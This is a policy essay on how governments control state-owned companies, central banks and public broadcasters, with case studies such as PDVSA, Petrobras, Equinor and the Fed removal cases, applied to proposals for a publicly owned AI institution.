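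A government must choose which body holds its shares. A transport ministry that owns the railway understands railways, but it may also set the rules the railway must follow. A central ownership unit separates ownership from regulation and lets a few specialists watch many companies. The OECD counts 29 of 55 jurisdictions with a centralised or coordinated model, but only six where one body does nothing except own companies. The United States is among the 15 that spread ownership across ministries and agencies, so the commission in Sanders's bill would be a new kind of owner there. In 41 of 51 jurisdictions, ownership units employ only public servants.

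The owner's main power is choosing the board. Under the OECD guidelines, governments should pick directors on merit, keep politicians who can influence the company off its board, and let the board hire and dismiss the chief executive. The OECD found that a quarter of jurisdictions do not formally ban elected politicians from serving as directors, and that only 60% expect boards to appoint and dismiss the chief executive. In the rest, a ministry or the head of government usually keeps that power.

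Many governments also sign performance contracts, which set targets such as a rate of profit or a number of rural branches and reward managers for meeting them. The economists Mary Shirley and Lixin Colin Xu (1998) studied 12 such contracts in six developing countries and found no general improvement in productivity or profitability. Managers knew more about their companies than the officials they bargained with, and could negotiate targets that were easy to meet.

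A minister can also instruct a company directly. New Zealand's law on state-owned enterprises lets ministers direct a board on some matters in writing, and they must then show the direction to parliament. A phone call can have the same effect without leaving a written record for parliament. The OECD discourages both. It advises governments to give companies "full operational autonomy" and to change their expectations of a company openly, and only when its mission has fundamentally changed. Boards have full autonomy over strategy in 27 of the 40 jurisdictions for which the OECD has data.

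External auditors check whether a company's accounts are accurate, but only half of jurisdictions require this of every state-owned company, according to the OECD. A company can also keep accurate accounts while doing things its owner would dislike. Finally, a government may hold a golden share, which lets it veto certain decisions, while owning little or nothing else of the company. According to the OECD, whether this amounts to control depends on how much the veto covers.

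Under the guidelines, the state should be an "informed and active owner" and stay out of management. A government that followed this advice in the benefits case would probably treat the 95% confidence threshold as a management matter. To decide the threshold themselves, ministers would have to include the acceptable number of wrongful refusals in their published expectations.

A government can have these instruments without using them. Ukraine has adopted a new law on state companies and an ownership policy, but the OECD (2026) still found gaps that weaken enforcement.

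### What studies of performance can establish

*From State to Market* (Megginson and Netter, 2001), the best-known survey of this literature, concludes that private firms are more efficient and more profitable than comparable state-owned ones. *From State to Market Revisited* (Mühlenkamp, 2013) disputes this, based on a review of 19 surveys and two meta-analyses, which pool earlier results statistically. The surveys cover about 250 studies, mainly of rich Western countries.

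Surveys comparing public and private firms disagree a great deal. One from 1982 covered 52 publications, of which only three found that public firms performed better. Another from 1986 covered 17, of which eight favoured public firms and four favoured private ones. A 1980 review concluded that private firms were more efficient, but a 1983 review of largely the same studies found no systematic evidence that public firms were less cost-effective. Mühlenkamp also objects to judging firms by profit, because a public water company that deliberately keeps prices low will look worse than a private monopoly that overcharges.

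*State Ownership and Political Connections* (Tihanyi, Aguilera and colleagues, 2019) combined 210 studies covering 139 countries and found that state ownership had a small negative effect on financial performance. State ownership had a much stronger effect on strategy, including how much companies borrow, spend on research and expand abroad. Esade's *The impact of political ideology on state-owned enterprises performance* summarises a related meta-analysis of 193 studies in 131 countries, which found that state companies did better financially under right-leaning governments.

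Both results are weak evidence that owners influence how companies behave, since companies without effective owners would have little reason to behave differently under different governments. But a state company may borrow more just because banks expect the state to repay the debt, even if no minister wants the company to borrow more.

Comparisons between state and private firms are harder to interpret because governments and buyers choose which companies they own. Suppose a government owns ten companies, five earning 10% and five earning 2%, and sells the better five because buyers want them. Private firms now average 10% and state firms 2%, although no company has changed. Governments also rescue failing firms and keep services that no investor would run. *Are some owners better than others in Czech privatized firms* (Iwasaki and Kočenda, 2017) pooled 1,171 estimates from 34 studies and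 found that domestic private owners did no better than the state, while foreign owners did much better. Foreign buyers may have improved the companies, chosen good ones, or both.

Losses can also cause intervention. When a minister intervenes in a company that is already losing money, the intervention will look like a cause of the losses in the data. National context matters as well. Iwasaki, Mizobata and Muravyev pooled 877 estimates for Russian firms and found a negative effect of government ownership at every level of government. Definitions of a state-owned company vary so much between countries that Arikan, Medina and Ruiz Casas (2026) had to build a new OECD dataset using a single definition.

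### What studies of control can establish

The closest thing to a large statistical study of control examines how a company's owners affect the turnover of its managers. *Corporate Ownership and Managerial Turnover in China and Eastern Europe* (Iwasaki, Ma and Mizobata, 2020) pooled 736 estimates from 31 studies on this question. In Eastern Europe, both large private shareholders and governments appeared to discipline managers. In China, the government and the Communist Party had so much control that private shareholders had little influence over top management.

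However, a manager who leaves may have failed, retired or been promoted. The best evidence would come from forced dismissals at badly performing companies, but Iwasaki and colleagues acknowledge that such evidence is "extremely scarce". Company law may also reveal little about who chooses managers. In China, the government and the party decide top appointments at state companies, although the law makes the shareholders' meeting the highest authority over them. Party officials often hold management posts even in private companies.

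Anna Menozzi, María Gutiérrez Urtiaga and Davide Vannoni (2012) studied 114 Italian local utilities between 1994 and 2004 and found that those with politically connected directors tended to have more employees and worse financial results. Causation could run the other way, since a town with high unemployment might want its utility to hire more people and put politicians on the board to make sure it does.

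The economist Paola Sapienza (2004) compared the interest rates that different Italian banks charged similar or identical firms, which reduced the selection problem. State-owned banks charged less than private ones, and less still in areas where the party affiliated with the bank was strong. This suggests that people with party interests, rather than the public, had some control over thousands of lending decisions.

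There is little good evidence on what central ownership units change. Slovenia set one up after its 2012–13 banking crisis, which followed heavy lending by its mostly state-owned banks to other state companies that could not repay. Citi's *2026 Perspectives for the Public Sector* (2026) credits the new holding company, which replaced operational control by ministries, with better oversight. But Slovenia adopted a new governance code as part of the same reforms, so nobody can isolate the unit's effect. Citi is also a bank that does business with governments, and its account is not a controlled study.

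Mark Thurber, David Hults and Patrick Heller (2011) compared ten oil-producing countries to see whether others should copy Norway in separating the state oil company from the ministry that makes policy and the body that regulates. The separation worked in countries with capable officials and strong political competition. Where officials lacked skills, they suggested that keeping the functions together for a time might work better. Ten cases cannot settle the matter, but the result fits delegation theory, in which a separate supervisor is useful only if it can learn something the company has not told it.

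### Companies that escaped, and companies that politicians used

Venezuela nationalised its oil industry in 1976 and put it under a state company, PDVSA. In 1982 the government took control of the company's large foreign-currency reserves to deal with a financial crisis. Bernard Mommer, an oil economist who later served in Hugo Chávez's government, argues that PDVSA's managers then set out to put money where politicians could not reach it. They bought refining businesses in Europe and the United States, including Citgo, and moved profits abroad by selling them Venezuelan oil at a discount under long-term contracts.

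Mommer, a critic of PDVSA, calculated that the company paid the state 71 cents of each dollar of gross income in 1981 and 39 cents in 2000. Part of the fall came from lower tax rates and costlier oilfields. PDVSA's defenders considered it one of the best-run state oil companies and thought that owning refineries secured buyers for Venezuela's heavy crude. They may be right about efficiency, but a company can follow a good commercial strategy that its owner never chose.

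The state eventually regained control when Chávez dismissed about 18,000 employees, roughly half the workforce, after a strike in late 2002 and early 2003. PDVSA then paid for the government's social programmes, and production declined over the following years, though underinvestment and later sanctions also contributed. The government had always had the formal authority to replace the managers, but it lacked people who could do their work.

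In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), the legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argue that the Chinese state has less control over the companies it owns, and more over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest. From 1994 to 2007, for example, most large state companies paid the government no dividends. The Communist Party controls appointments to the top jobs, but it may still struggle to direct how an executive runs a huge company, especially if his political rank is as high as that of the officials supervising him.

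Brazil's federal government held just over half the voting shares in the oil company Petrobras, and parties in the governing coalition influenced who got senior posts. Paulo Roberto Costa, who ran the refining division from 2004 to 2012, testified that contractors added about 3% to the price of contracts and passed the money to politicians. In its delayed accounts for 2014, Petrobras wrote off 6.2 billion reais, about $2 billion, for corruption. The government also openly used the company to hold down inflation, keeping petrol and diesel prices low from 2011 to 2014 while Petrobras imported fuel at a loss.

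The cheap fuel is harder to judge than the bribes. An elected government chose to subsidize fuel, and voters could see the price at the pump, so in one sense the public owner was in control. But voters could not see how much the subsidy was costing them. If the government had paid for it from its own budget, the legislature would have debated the amount.

### How Norway acts as an owner

Supporters of public ownership often use Norway as a model. The OECD reports that Norway sorts its state-owned companies into those that should earn the highest sustainable return and those that serve other public goals. Equinor, the oil company formerly called Statoil, and the telecoms company Telenor are in the first group. Ministers meet managers and ask questions, but offer their comments only as advice. To decide something, the state is supposed to vote at a general meeting.

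Norway faced a problem like Venezuela's by the early 1980s, when many politicians feared that Statoil was becoming too rich to control. From 1985 the state took over a large part of the company's oilfield holdings, so that most of the income went straight to the treasury. After Statoil's Mongstad refinery went about 6 billion kroner over budget, the board members lost their seats in 1987 and the chief executive left. Geologists at Norway's petroleum directorate also received data from every well, so the ministry could question Statoil without relying on its managers for information.

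That knowledge did not extend to business abroad. Equinor lost about $21.5 billion in the United States between 2007 and 2019, according to a review that its board commissioned from the accountants PwC. The state owned more than 60% of the company throughout. Equinor had combined its American results with those of other countries, which made the losses hard to see. The oil minister demanded an explanation after the newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv* drew attention to the scale of the losses in May 2020.

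Shareholders also tested whether the state would use its votes to change strategy. When environmental groups proposed that Statoil leave Canada's oil sands, the state voted with the board against the proposal. The company sold its oil sands business in 2016 for commercial reasons. In 2022 the government told its companies to set climate targets in line with the Paris Agreement. In February 2025 Equinor (formerly Statoil) dropped its aim of putting half its gross investment into renewable and low-carbon energy by 2030, and the government left the board in place.

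The Norwegian state forced out Telenor's chairman, Svein Aaser, in 2015. He resigned after the trade minister, Monica Mæland, said she no longer had confidence in him because he had not told her everything about a bribery case at VimpelCom, a company in which Telenor held a large stake. Forcing out a chairman for this gives later chairmen a good reason to keep the minister informed.

Telenor's exit from Myanmar further tested the Norwegian state's restraint as an owner. After the military coup of February 2021, the new rulers wanted telephone companies to activate interception equipment. Telenor decided to sell its business there, which had about 18 million customers, to the Lebanese M1 Group for $105 million. The regime would approve the sale only if it included a local partner, and the eventual partner had business links to the military. Activists warned that the buyer would receive call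 records that could identify opponents of the regime. The Norwegian government treated the sale as a decision for Telenor's board, and it went through in March 2022.

Staying could also have harmed customers, so the sale may have been the least bad choice. But with 54% of the votes, the state could have called a general meeting and voted on the sale. It chose not to, even though human rights were at stake and its own policy tells companies to respect them. Customers in Myanmar had no vote on whether the state used this power.

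### Did the oil fund make Norway softer on oil?

Norway's oil fund is separate from the state's shares in Equinor. It invests only abroad, and its rules bar it from holding more than 10% of the votes in a listed company. On average, it owns about 1.5% of each listed company. It can vote, ask questions and sell its shares, but it can rarely force a change.

The fund's exclusions are therefore hard to credit with results. The fund excluded the mining company Rio Tinto in 2008 over environmental damage at a mine in Indonesia and readmitted it in 2019, after Rio Tinto had sold its interest in the mine. The exclusion may not have prompted the sale, since the buyer was an Indonesian state company whose government had long wanted control of the mine. The mine also kept operating after the sale.

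In Schneier on Security, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier go further and claim that dependence on oil companies has inhibited Norway's action on climate change. They give no data, and the history of Norway's sovereign wealth fund partly contradicts them. In 2017 Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, proposed selling all its oil and gas shares, arguing that a country that already depends on oil is safer owning other assets. In 2019 the government agreed to sell only the shares in companies that just explore for and produce oil and gas, and the fund kept its shares in the oil majors.

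Norway still licenses new oilfields, and in 2020 it gave the industry temporary tax relief that encouraged investment. It has also taxed offshore carbon emissions since 1991. The state had an interest in oil before the fund received its first money in 1996, and it would keep that interest if every share were sold, because it taxes oil profits at 78%. Britain has no oil fund or state oil company, yet in 2015 its parliament made it a legal objective to recover as much North Sea oil and gas as is economic. Two countries are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that the fund is what makes a government favour oil.

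The wider claim, that governments go easy on industries that pay them, is more plausible. It also applies to taxes, including the levy on data centres' energy use that Sanders and Schneier support, because the government would collect more as the industry used more energy. The best Norwegian evidence for it is from November 2025, when parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while the government had the rules rewritten. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in technology companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which were among its largest holdings.

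### Two American interventions

People's Policy Project cites the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and U.S. Steel as examples of the detailed control that ownership allows. In August 2020, President Trump dismissed the TVA's chairman and another director over a plan to outsource information-technology jobs to contractors, some of which employed foreign workers. The TVA withdrew the plan within days. Trump had learned of the plan from a television advertisement that a campaign group ran to get his attention.

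The refusal was real and it held, but it worked because of the power to dismiss directors and a campaigner who knew which channel the president watched. The power to dismiss directors can also stop an institution from functioning. Trump dismissed more TVA directors in 2025, and for months the board had too few members to take major decisions. People's Policy Project seems to overlook this when it calls the halt to outsourcing the most momentous thing he has done with existing state companies.

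The government got its golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition for allowing Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company in June 2025. The share covers decisions including moving the headquarters and closing certain plants early. In September the company planned to stop processing steel at Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay about 800 workers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly told the chief executive that the administration would not allow it, and the company dropped the plan.

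This is weaker evidence for public ownership than it looks, because the government bought nothing. It had the power to block a foreign takeover and approved it in exchange for a veto. A government could attach similar conditions to export licences or data centre permits without owning any part of an AI company.

Neither case shows how much of a company's conduct the president controls. Suppose he would object to 40 decisions a year if he knew about them, and the news media report two. If he reverses both, he wins every public dispute but changes only 5% of the decisions he would object to. Managers who fear his reaction may avoid other such decisions, which would raise the figure. They may also make the same decisions less visibly.

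### The six tests

| Test | PDVSA before 2003 | Petrobras, 2004–2014 | Equinor and Telenor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Managers largely set the strategy | Cheap fuel overrode the commercial goals | Published, but Equinor kept its board after weakening a climate aim |
| Information | Weak, because most oil experts worked for the company | Police and prosecutors exposed the bribery | Strong on Norwegian oilfields, weak on operations abroad |
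| Refusal | Little effect on expansion abroad | Ministers held down fuel prices | Rare, and no vote on the Myanmar sale |
| Recovery | The state took over in 2003 and lost half the staff | Not tried | Easier at home, where other firms can run oilfields |
| Challenge | Little beyond national elections | Investors in the United States won a $2.95 billion settlement | Myanmar customers could complain to a body without binding powers |
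| Removal | Legally easy, costly in practice | Easy, and parties used it for patronage | The Mongstad board and a Telenor chairman lost their posts |

Petrobras does well on the refusal and removal tests, but its case shows that those two tests are not enough on their own. Politicians had plenty of control over the company, and some of them used that control to steal from the public. The result on the challenge test is also perverse. Investors who had bought securities in the United States won compensation from Petrobras, and Brazilian citizens, as the company's largest owners, bore part of the cost.

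Norway's better results come mostly from institutions outside its companies, such as the petroleum directorate, a critical press and a parliament that questions ministers. A country that copied Norway's shareholdings without these institutions would receive dividends but perhaps little else. An official on the board is no substitute for them, as Britain's Post Office had one and still defended faulty accounting software for years.

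### When the owner's analysts use AI

The OECD already advises ownership units to use digital technologies to monitor companies. A unit with six analysts for 60 companies could use an AI system to search every board paper and ten years of accounts for each company, and find, for example, that a company has stopped reporting a business with large losses separately. Officials could also use it to compare a proposed target with what similar companies achieve elsewhere, which would help with the problem Shirley and Xu found in performance contracts.

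An AI system that summarized company reports for the government would still depend on what the companies disclosed. If Equinor's published accounts combined American results with others, no reader could separate them from the accounts alone. An analyst would have to suspect that the underlying records mattered, and the government would have to demand them. Companies would also learn that an AI reads their reports first, and could write them so that it produces a reassuring summary.

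Analysts may lose the habit of suspicion if they only edit summaries. Each year, the unit could have them study a few randomly chosen companies from the original records, without AI, and compare their findings with the system's. If six analysts each studied one of 60 companies, they would cover a tenth of the portfolio and stay in practice, but they would have less time for other work.

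## What central banks show about delegation to experts

Norway's ministers have the votes to direct Equinor but usually choose not to use them. Many governments have gone further with interest rates, passing laws that stop ministers from setting them. New Zealand did this in 1989 and Britain in 1998, and the first euro countries handed the decision to the European Central Bank (ECB) in 1999.

Governments that let central banks set interest rates had already seen the results of political control. Lower rates raise spending and employment fairly soon, while much of the inflation arrives later, possibly after the next election. President Richard Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, who chaired the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), to keep interest rates low before the 1972 election. Inflation reached about 24% in Britain in 1975 and over 13% in the United States in 1980, though oil prices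 caused part of it.

### Why an owner may gain by binding itself

The main economic argument for central bank independence doesn't depend on elections. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set it out in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon built a simple model of it in 1983.

Suppose everyone would like inflation of 2%. Let π be inflation in points above 2%, and let πᵉ be the figure people expected when they agreed wages. Inflation above what they expected makes labour cheap for employers and raises output *y*, measured as a percentage above normal:

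*y* = π − πᵉ

The government would like output to be *k* above normal, perhaps because taxes keep employment too low. It wants to minimise

π² + λ(*y* − *k*)²

where λ is the weight it puts on output. Once people have agreed wages, πᵉ is fixed, and the government's best choice is

π = λ(πᵉ + *k*)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1 and *k* = 3, if people believe a promise of 2% inflation, the government does best by breaking it and delivering 3.5%. Output rises to 1.5% above normal, and the government's loss falls from 9 to 4.5. But people can work this out too. If they expect 3.5%, the government's best choice becomes 4.25%. Expected and actual inflation keep rising in this way until both reach 5%, where the harm from another surprise increase would outweigh the benefit of higher output.

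At 5% inflation, output is back to normal and the loss is 18, twice what it would have been if the government could have kept its promise. The extra three percentage points, λ*k*, are called the inflation bias. More information wouldn't help the government, because it already knows everything in the model.

Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. He also warned that such a banker does less to soften a recession when, say, the oil price jumps. The table includes shocks to output with a standard deviation of 2%, and its results are scored by the public's own preferences.

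| Who sets interest rates | Average inflation | Share of a shock that reaches output | Public's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government that shares the public's preferences (weight 1) | 5% | 50% | 20 |
| A banker who puts a weight of 0.2 on output | 2.6% | 83% | 12.2 |
| A banker who cares only about inflation (weight 0) | 2% | 100% | 13 |

An owner in Aghion and Tirole's model wants an adviser who agrees with her, but in Rogoff's model she gains from one who disagrees with her, as long as the disagreement is in the right direction and not too large.

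A public AI developer might face a similar temptation. For example, the government might promise to finish safety tests before each release, but then a foreign rival releases first and ministers want to skip the last month of testing. A board that cares about safety more than voters do could keep the promise. But Rogoff's argument works only if it is known in advance which way the government will be tempted to err. If the same board decided whether to use AI for faster medical diagnosis, its extra caution might delay something patients need.

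Some economists doubt that the temptation explains much even in monetary policy. Alan Blinder, the Fed's vice-chair in the mid-1990s, wrote that he never saw it among his colleagues. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995), Bennett McCallum objected that a government that cannot keep a promise about inflation may also fail to keep its promise to leave the banker alone. Delegation then helps only if removing the banker is slower or harder than cutting interest rates.

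### The evidence on independence and inflation

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries over 1955–1988 in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with averages ranging from 3% in Germany to 8.5% in Spain. Independence had no clear relation to growth, unemployment or how much either varied. This suggests that low inflation did not require slower growth or higher unemployment. It also fits poorly with Rogoff's model, which predicts that output will vary more under the central banker he proposes.

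Sixteen averages are not enough to separate the effect of a law from the effect of a country's politics. Adam Posen argued that where banks and other financial firms strongly oppose inflation, they lobby for both low inflation and an independent central bank. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that independence explained little about inflation once they allowed for openness to trade, public debt and other differences between countries. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found that legal independence was associated with low inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where inflation was more closely related to the turnover of central bank governors.

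Later studies are more supportive of the original finding. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) pooled the published studies and found signs that journals had favoured positive results, but the association remained after they corrected for this. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) also found an association across 118 developing countries, using newer data on central bank laws.

The British case is closer to an experiment. The new Labour government surprised investors in May 1997 by announcing that the Bank of England would set interest rates. The long-run inflation rate implied by bond prices then fell by about half a percentage point within weeks. British attitudes to inflation can't have changed that fast, so the announcement probably caused most of the fall. This is evidence about investors' expectations, though, not about later inflation.

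The inflation of 2021 to 2023 was a harder test. Inflation peaked at 9.1% in the United States, 10.6% in the euro area and 11.1% in Britain, all of which had independent central banks aiming for 2%. The Fed first raised rates in March 2022, when US inflation was already near 8%. Independence evidently doesn't protect a central bank from misjudging the economy.

The banks then raised rates steeply, which was unpopular, and no government stopped them. British inflation was back at 2% by May 2024, though it had risen to 3.8% by July 2025. Energy prices would have brought inflation down somewhat anyway. Because nearly every rich country had delegated the decision, there is no good comparison group. The nearest contrast is Turkey, where President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three governors between 2019 and 2021 and pressed for rate cuts while inflation was rising. Turkish inflation passed 85%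 in October 2022. Turkey had other problems, but few economists would attribute a gap that large to them alone.

### How elected governments keep some control

Britain's finance minister, the Chancellor, still chooses the goal. The Bank of England chooses the means.

| Instrument | How it works at the Bank of England | What an AI institution would need |
|---|---|---|
| Published target | The Chancellor sets 2% inflation, and the statistics office measures it | An outcome that outsiders can measure |
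| Open letter | The governor must explain any miss of more than one point | A figure that triggers the letter |
| Minutes and votes | The Bank publishes how each member voted | A committee that takes the important decisions itself |
| Hearings | Members of parliament question the rate-setters | Questioners with their own sources of information |
| Fixed terms | The governor serves one term of eight years | A reason to keep ministers at a distance |
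| Override | The Treasury may give directions in extreme circumstances, subject to parliament's approval | Staff who could carry out the directions |

Members can outvote the governor, as they did in August 2005, when the committee cut rates by five votes to four against Mervyn King. Since November 2025 the minutes have also included each member's explanation of their vote. The Treasury has never used its power to override the committee, but as with any unused veto, it is hard to know what this shows.

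An AI institution could quickly copy central banks' minutes and hearings, but the target and the letter explaining a miss are much harder to copy. Suppose an institution has five goals, each with its own indicator, and bad luck alone pushes each indicator out of range in 20% of quarters. If the indicators are independent, the head would owe parliament a letter in 67% of quarters, and people would soon stop reading them. Choosing only the goal that is easiest to measure creates a different problem. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest.

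A central bank's failures are also unusually easy to detect, because inflation figures come out every month, shoppers can compare them with their own bills, and one institution has a large influence on inflation. An owner can learn much less from a safety record. Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year under careless managers and a 1% chance under careful ones. The chance of ten years without an accident is then 82% under the careless managers and 90% under the careful ones, so a decade without an accident would barely help a legislature tell which kind it had appointed.

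Central banks therefore support only the fairly narrow claim that elected governments can hand a technical decision to experts for decades and still choose the goal, when the goal is one number that somebody else measures. The same arrangement may be enough for single tasks inside a larger AI institution. In the benefits case, the legislature could set a limit of 20 wrongful refusals per 1,000, have outside caseworkers re-decide a sample every quarter, and require an open letter whenever they find more than 30 per 1,000. Under Tucker's conditions, the legislature would have to set that limit itself. These measures wouldn't help it judge an AI developer told to pursue safety, jobs and competition together.

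### Who overrules the model

Rate-setters depend on models that few of them could build. In *Forecasting for Monetary Policy Making and Communication at the Bank of England* (2024), Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Fed, examined how the Bank uses its models. He found that its recent forecasting errors were large but similar to those of other forecasters. But staff worked with outdated software, and the main model, COMPASS, had serious shortcomings. Covering these with smaller models and manual adjustments left staff little time to study why forecasts had failed. Bernanke made 12 recommendations, of which new software was the most urgent, and advised the Bank to publish more alternative scenarios.

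The nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee clearly hold formal authority over the forecast. They discuss the staff's work, change the assumptions they disagree with and then vote on the interest rate. They overrule the model so routinely that counting overrides would make little sense. Frequent adjustments also make the forecast harder to assess, because nobody can easily tell whether an error came from the model or from the people correcting it.

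People who can overrule an adviser don't always improve on the advice. Christina and David Romer (2008) compared forecasts by the Fed's staff with those of its policymakers, who had seen the staff's figures. The policymakers' forecasts added almost no useful information about inflation to what the staff had already provided. Yet the policymakers seem to have acted on their differences with the staff when they set interest rates.

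Newer forecasting methods may reproduce the corrections that experts make to model forecasts. In 2023, the ECB economists Michele Lenza and Joan Paredes, with Inès Moutachaker, tested a machine-learning model on euro area inflation. Its forecasts moved closely with the ECB's published forecasts, although most of the ECB's standard models are simpler, linear ones. The researchers suggest that the experts' adjustments had been supplying what the linear models lacked. If so, a bank could automate some of those adjustments, and its staff would get less practice at making them.

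Central banks have been adopting AI mainly for the work that comes before a decision. In October 2025, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, told the G20 governments that central banks were using AI to compile statistics, analyse the economy, oversee payments and supervise banks. Michele Bullock, governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, said in September 2025 that she was not suggesting AI should set monetary policy, and described it as help for research and analysis. Using AI this way keeps formal authority with people, but a committee whose members all read the same AI summary could still lose some real authority.

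*Governance of AI Adoption in Central Banks*, a BIS report from January 2025, recommends that central banks keep an inventory of their AI tools, monitor them and report incidents. None of these steps would show how often officials reject a tool's advice. A bank could measure this by recording the model's forecast before the committee sees it, and then the committee's own forecast. Comparing both with actual inflation would show which forecast was more accurate. The major central banks do not regularly publish how often their staff overrule AI, so outsiders cannot know.

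### Who may dismiss the experts

McCallum doubted whether governments would leave the banker alone, and that question came before the American courts after President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors, in August 2025. No president had tried to remove a Fed governor before. Trump had also dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The Supreme Court decided both cases on 29 June 2026.

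The law allowed a president to dismiss an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump claimed none of these. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 precedent. Its reasoning is close to a theory of delegation chains. The Court argues that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, whom voters can hold responsible, so the officials who use that power must answer to him. It cites James Madison's "chain of dependence", which runs from the lowest officials to the president and from him to the community. It adds that officials whom a president can't dismiss often answer to Congress instead of the public.

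In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor expected dozens of independent commissions to become "purely executive agencies" (Financial Express, *SCOTUS expands Trump powers over independent govt agencies*, 2026). The ruling certainly strengthens the president's control over officials. It is less clear whether voters also gain control, since they choose a president once every four years and few base that choice on competition law.

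In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to let Trump remove Cook while her lawsuit continued. By law, a president may dismiss a governor "for cause". Trump alleged that Cook had made false statements on mortgage applications before she joined the Fed, which she denies. The majority ruled narrowly that he had not given her proper notice of the evidence or a chance to respond, and that a social media post demanding her resignation was not enough.

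The majority also held that courts may review a president's reasons for removing a governor, and that "cause" sets a substantial threshold. It said judges should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's duties, and whether the president merely wants a more agreeable replacement. The majority did not fully define "cause" or decide whether the allegations against Cook were true.

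Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote both majority opinions, justified the difference by history. Alexander Hamilton wanted private directors for the first national bank so that it could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies", which is roughly the argument Barro and Gordon later formalised for binding the government. Roberts also argued that a governor who knew that any misstep could become a pretext for dismissal would vote with that in mind. Congress can still end this arrangement by changing the law to let presidents dismiss governors at will.

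*Takeaways from the Supreme Court's decisions expanding Trump's firing power* (Fritze and Cole, 2026) quotes Slaughter's complaint that "Somehow Wall Street is special". Her complaint is reasonable if central banks are independent because politicians would be tempted to misuse their powers. A president might want a competition regulator to spare a friendly company before an election just as much as he wants cheaper credit. The Court's exception depends on the long history of national banks, and few other institutions have a similar history.

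The ruling allowed Trump to try again with a proper procedure. On 7 October 2026 he set up a committee of three administration officials to investigate Cook. National Law Review's *Trump Committee to Hold Hearing on Possible Removal of Lisa D. Cook* gave the hearing date as 14 December. Cook declined to attend. Her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

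Meanwhile, the Fed raised interest rates in September, although Trump wanted them lower and had appointed its new chairman, Kevin Warsh (The Straits Times, *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*). This is good evidence that the law was binding the president. The chairman has only one of the 12 votes on interest rates. The governors' 14-year terms are staggered, so a president can normally count on filling only two of the seven seats in four years. Dismissing governors would get around that limit, so it matters a lot what counts as "cause" for dismissal.

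The two rulings also bear on the commission in Sanders's AI bill, which would protect its members from dismissal in nearly the same words as the FTC's statute. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, concludes from *Slaughter* that Congress can't shield the heads of executive agencies from dismissal. If courts treated the AI commission as an executive agency, a president could replace all its members at will, subject to the Senate's approval of their successors. The Court left the limits of executive power undefined, and the commission's lawyers might reply that voting shares is an investor's role that falls outside it, though they couldn't cite an eighteenth-century precedent involving AI companies.

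## What public broadcasters show about funding and appointment powers

The greater danger with a public broadcaster is that the government, which acts for the public as owner, gains too much control over what the public hears. A legislature that lets a central bank set interest rates risks losing control of the experts instead. A publicly owned AI model that answers questions about politics would carry the same risk as a public broadcaster.

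Most public broadcasters have a similar design. A law or charter sets their duties and promises them independence. A board oversees the director-general, who runs the organisation. The money comes from a licence fee, a tax or a government grant, and an outside regulator enforces standards. The BBC, for example, works under a royal charter that lasts about ten years. The British government chooses five of the 14 board members, including the chair, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, handles complaints that the BBC has not settled.

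Ministers can usually influence a public broadcaster's news without rewriting it, by appointing people who already agree with them or making managers worry about next year's budget. Hanretty (2009), in *The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters*, adds that oversight can be a punishment. Managers who face repeated hostile questions from politicians may choose bland programmes to avoid further questioning. So while hearings help a legislature learn what a central bank is doing, they can make a broadcaster less willing to report on the legislature.

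### Measuring political interference

Nobody can observe every decision in a newsroom, so Hanretty borrowed a measure from research on central banks. His independence score is

*I* = 1 − (TOR + VUL)/2

where TOR is one divided by the average number of years a chief executive stays, and VUL is the share of changes of government followed within six months by a new chief executive. If chief executives stay four years on average and half of all new governments get a new one within six months, the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.5)/2, or 0.625.

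Hanretty scored 36 broadcasters, counting Italy's Rai and France Télévisions twice because the laws governing them had changed. Together, the broadcasters had had 266 chief executives. Switzerland's broadcaster scored highest, at 0.96, and the BBC scored 0.89. Hungary's MTV scored 0.36, and six of its 14 directors had lasted less than a year.

Public broadcasters with stronger legal protection were more independent, as were those in countries where more people read newspapers, a measure used as a stand-in for professional journalism. These two factors and an adjustment for post-communist countries explained just over half of the variation in independence. Polarised parties and a partisan civil service added little.

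Legal protection has a moderate estimated effect on independence. Going from the weakest protection in the sample to the strongest raises the predicted independence score by about 0.28. Hanretty predicted that a 2006 law would lift Spain's RTVE from 0.49 to 0.78, but the estimated effect of legal protection accounts for only about 0.12 of that rise. The rest assumes that RTVE, which had been less independent than predicted under its old law, would no longer fall short of its predicted score. In 2012 a new Spanish government changed the law by decree so that its own majority could choose RTVE's president without opposition votes.

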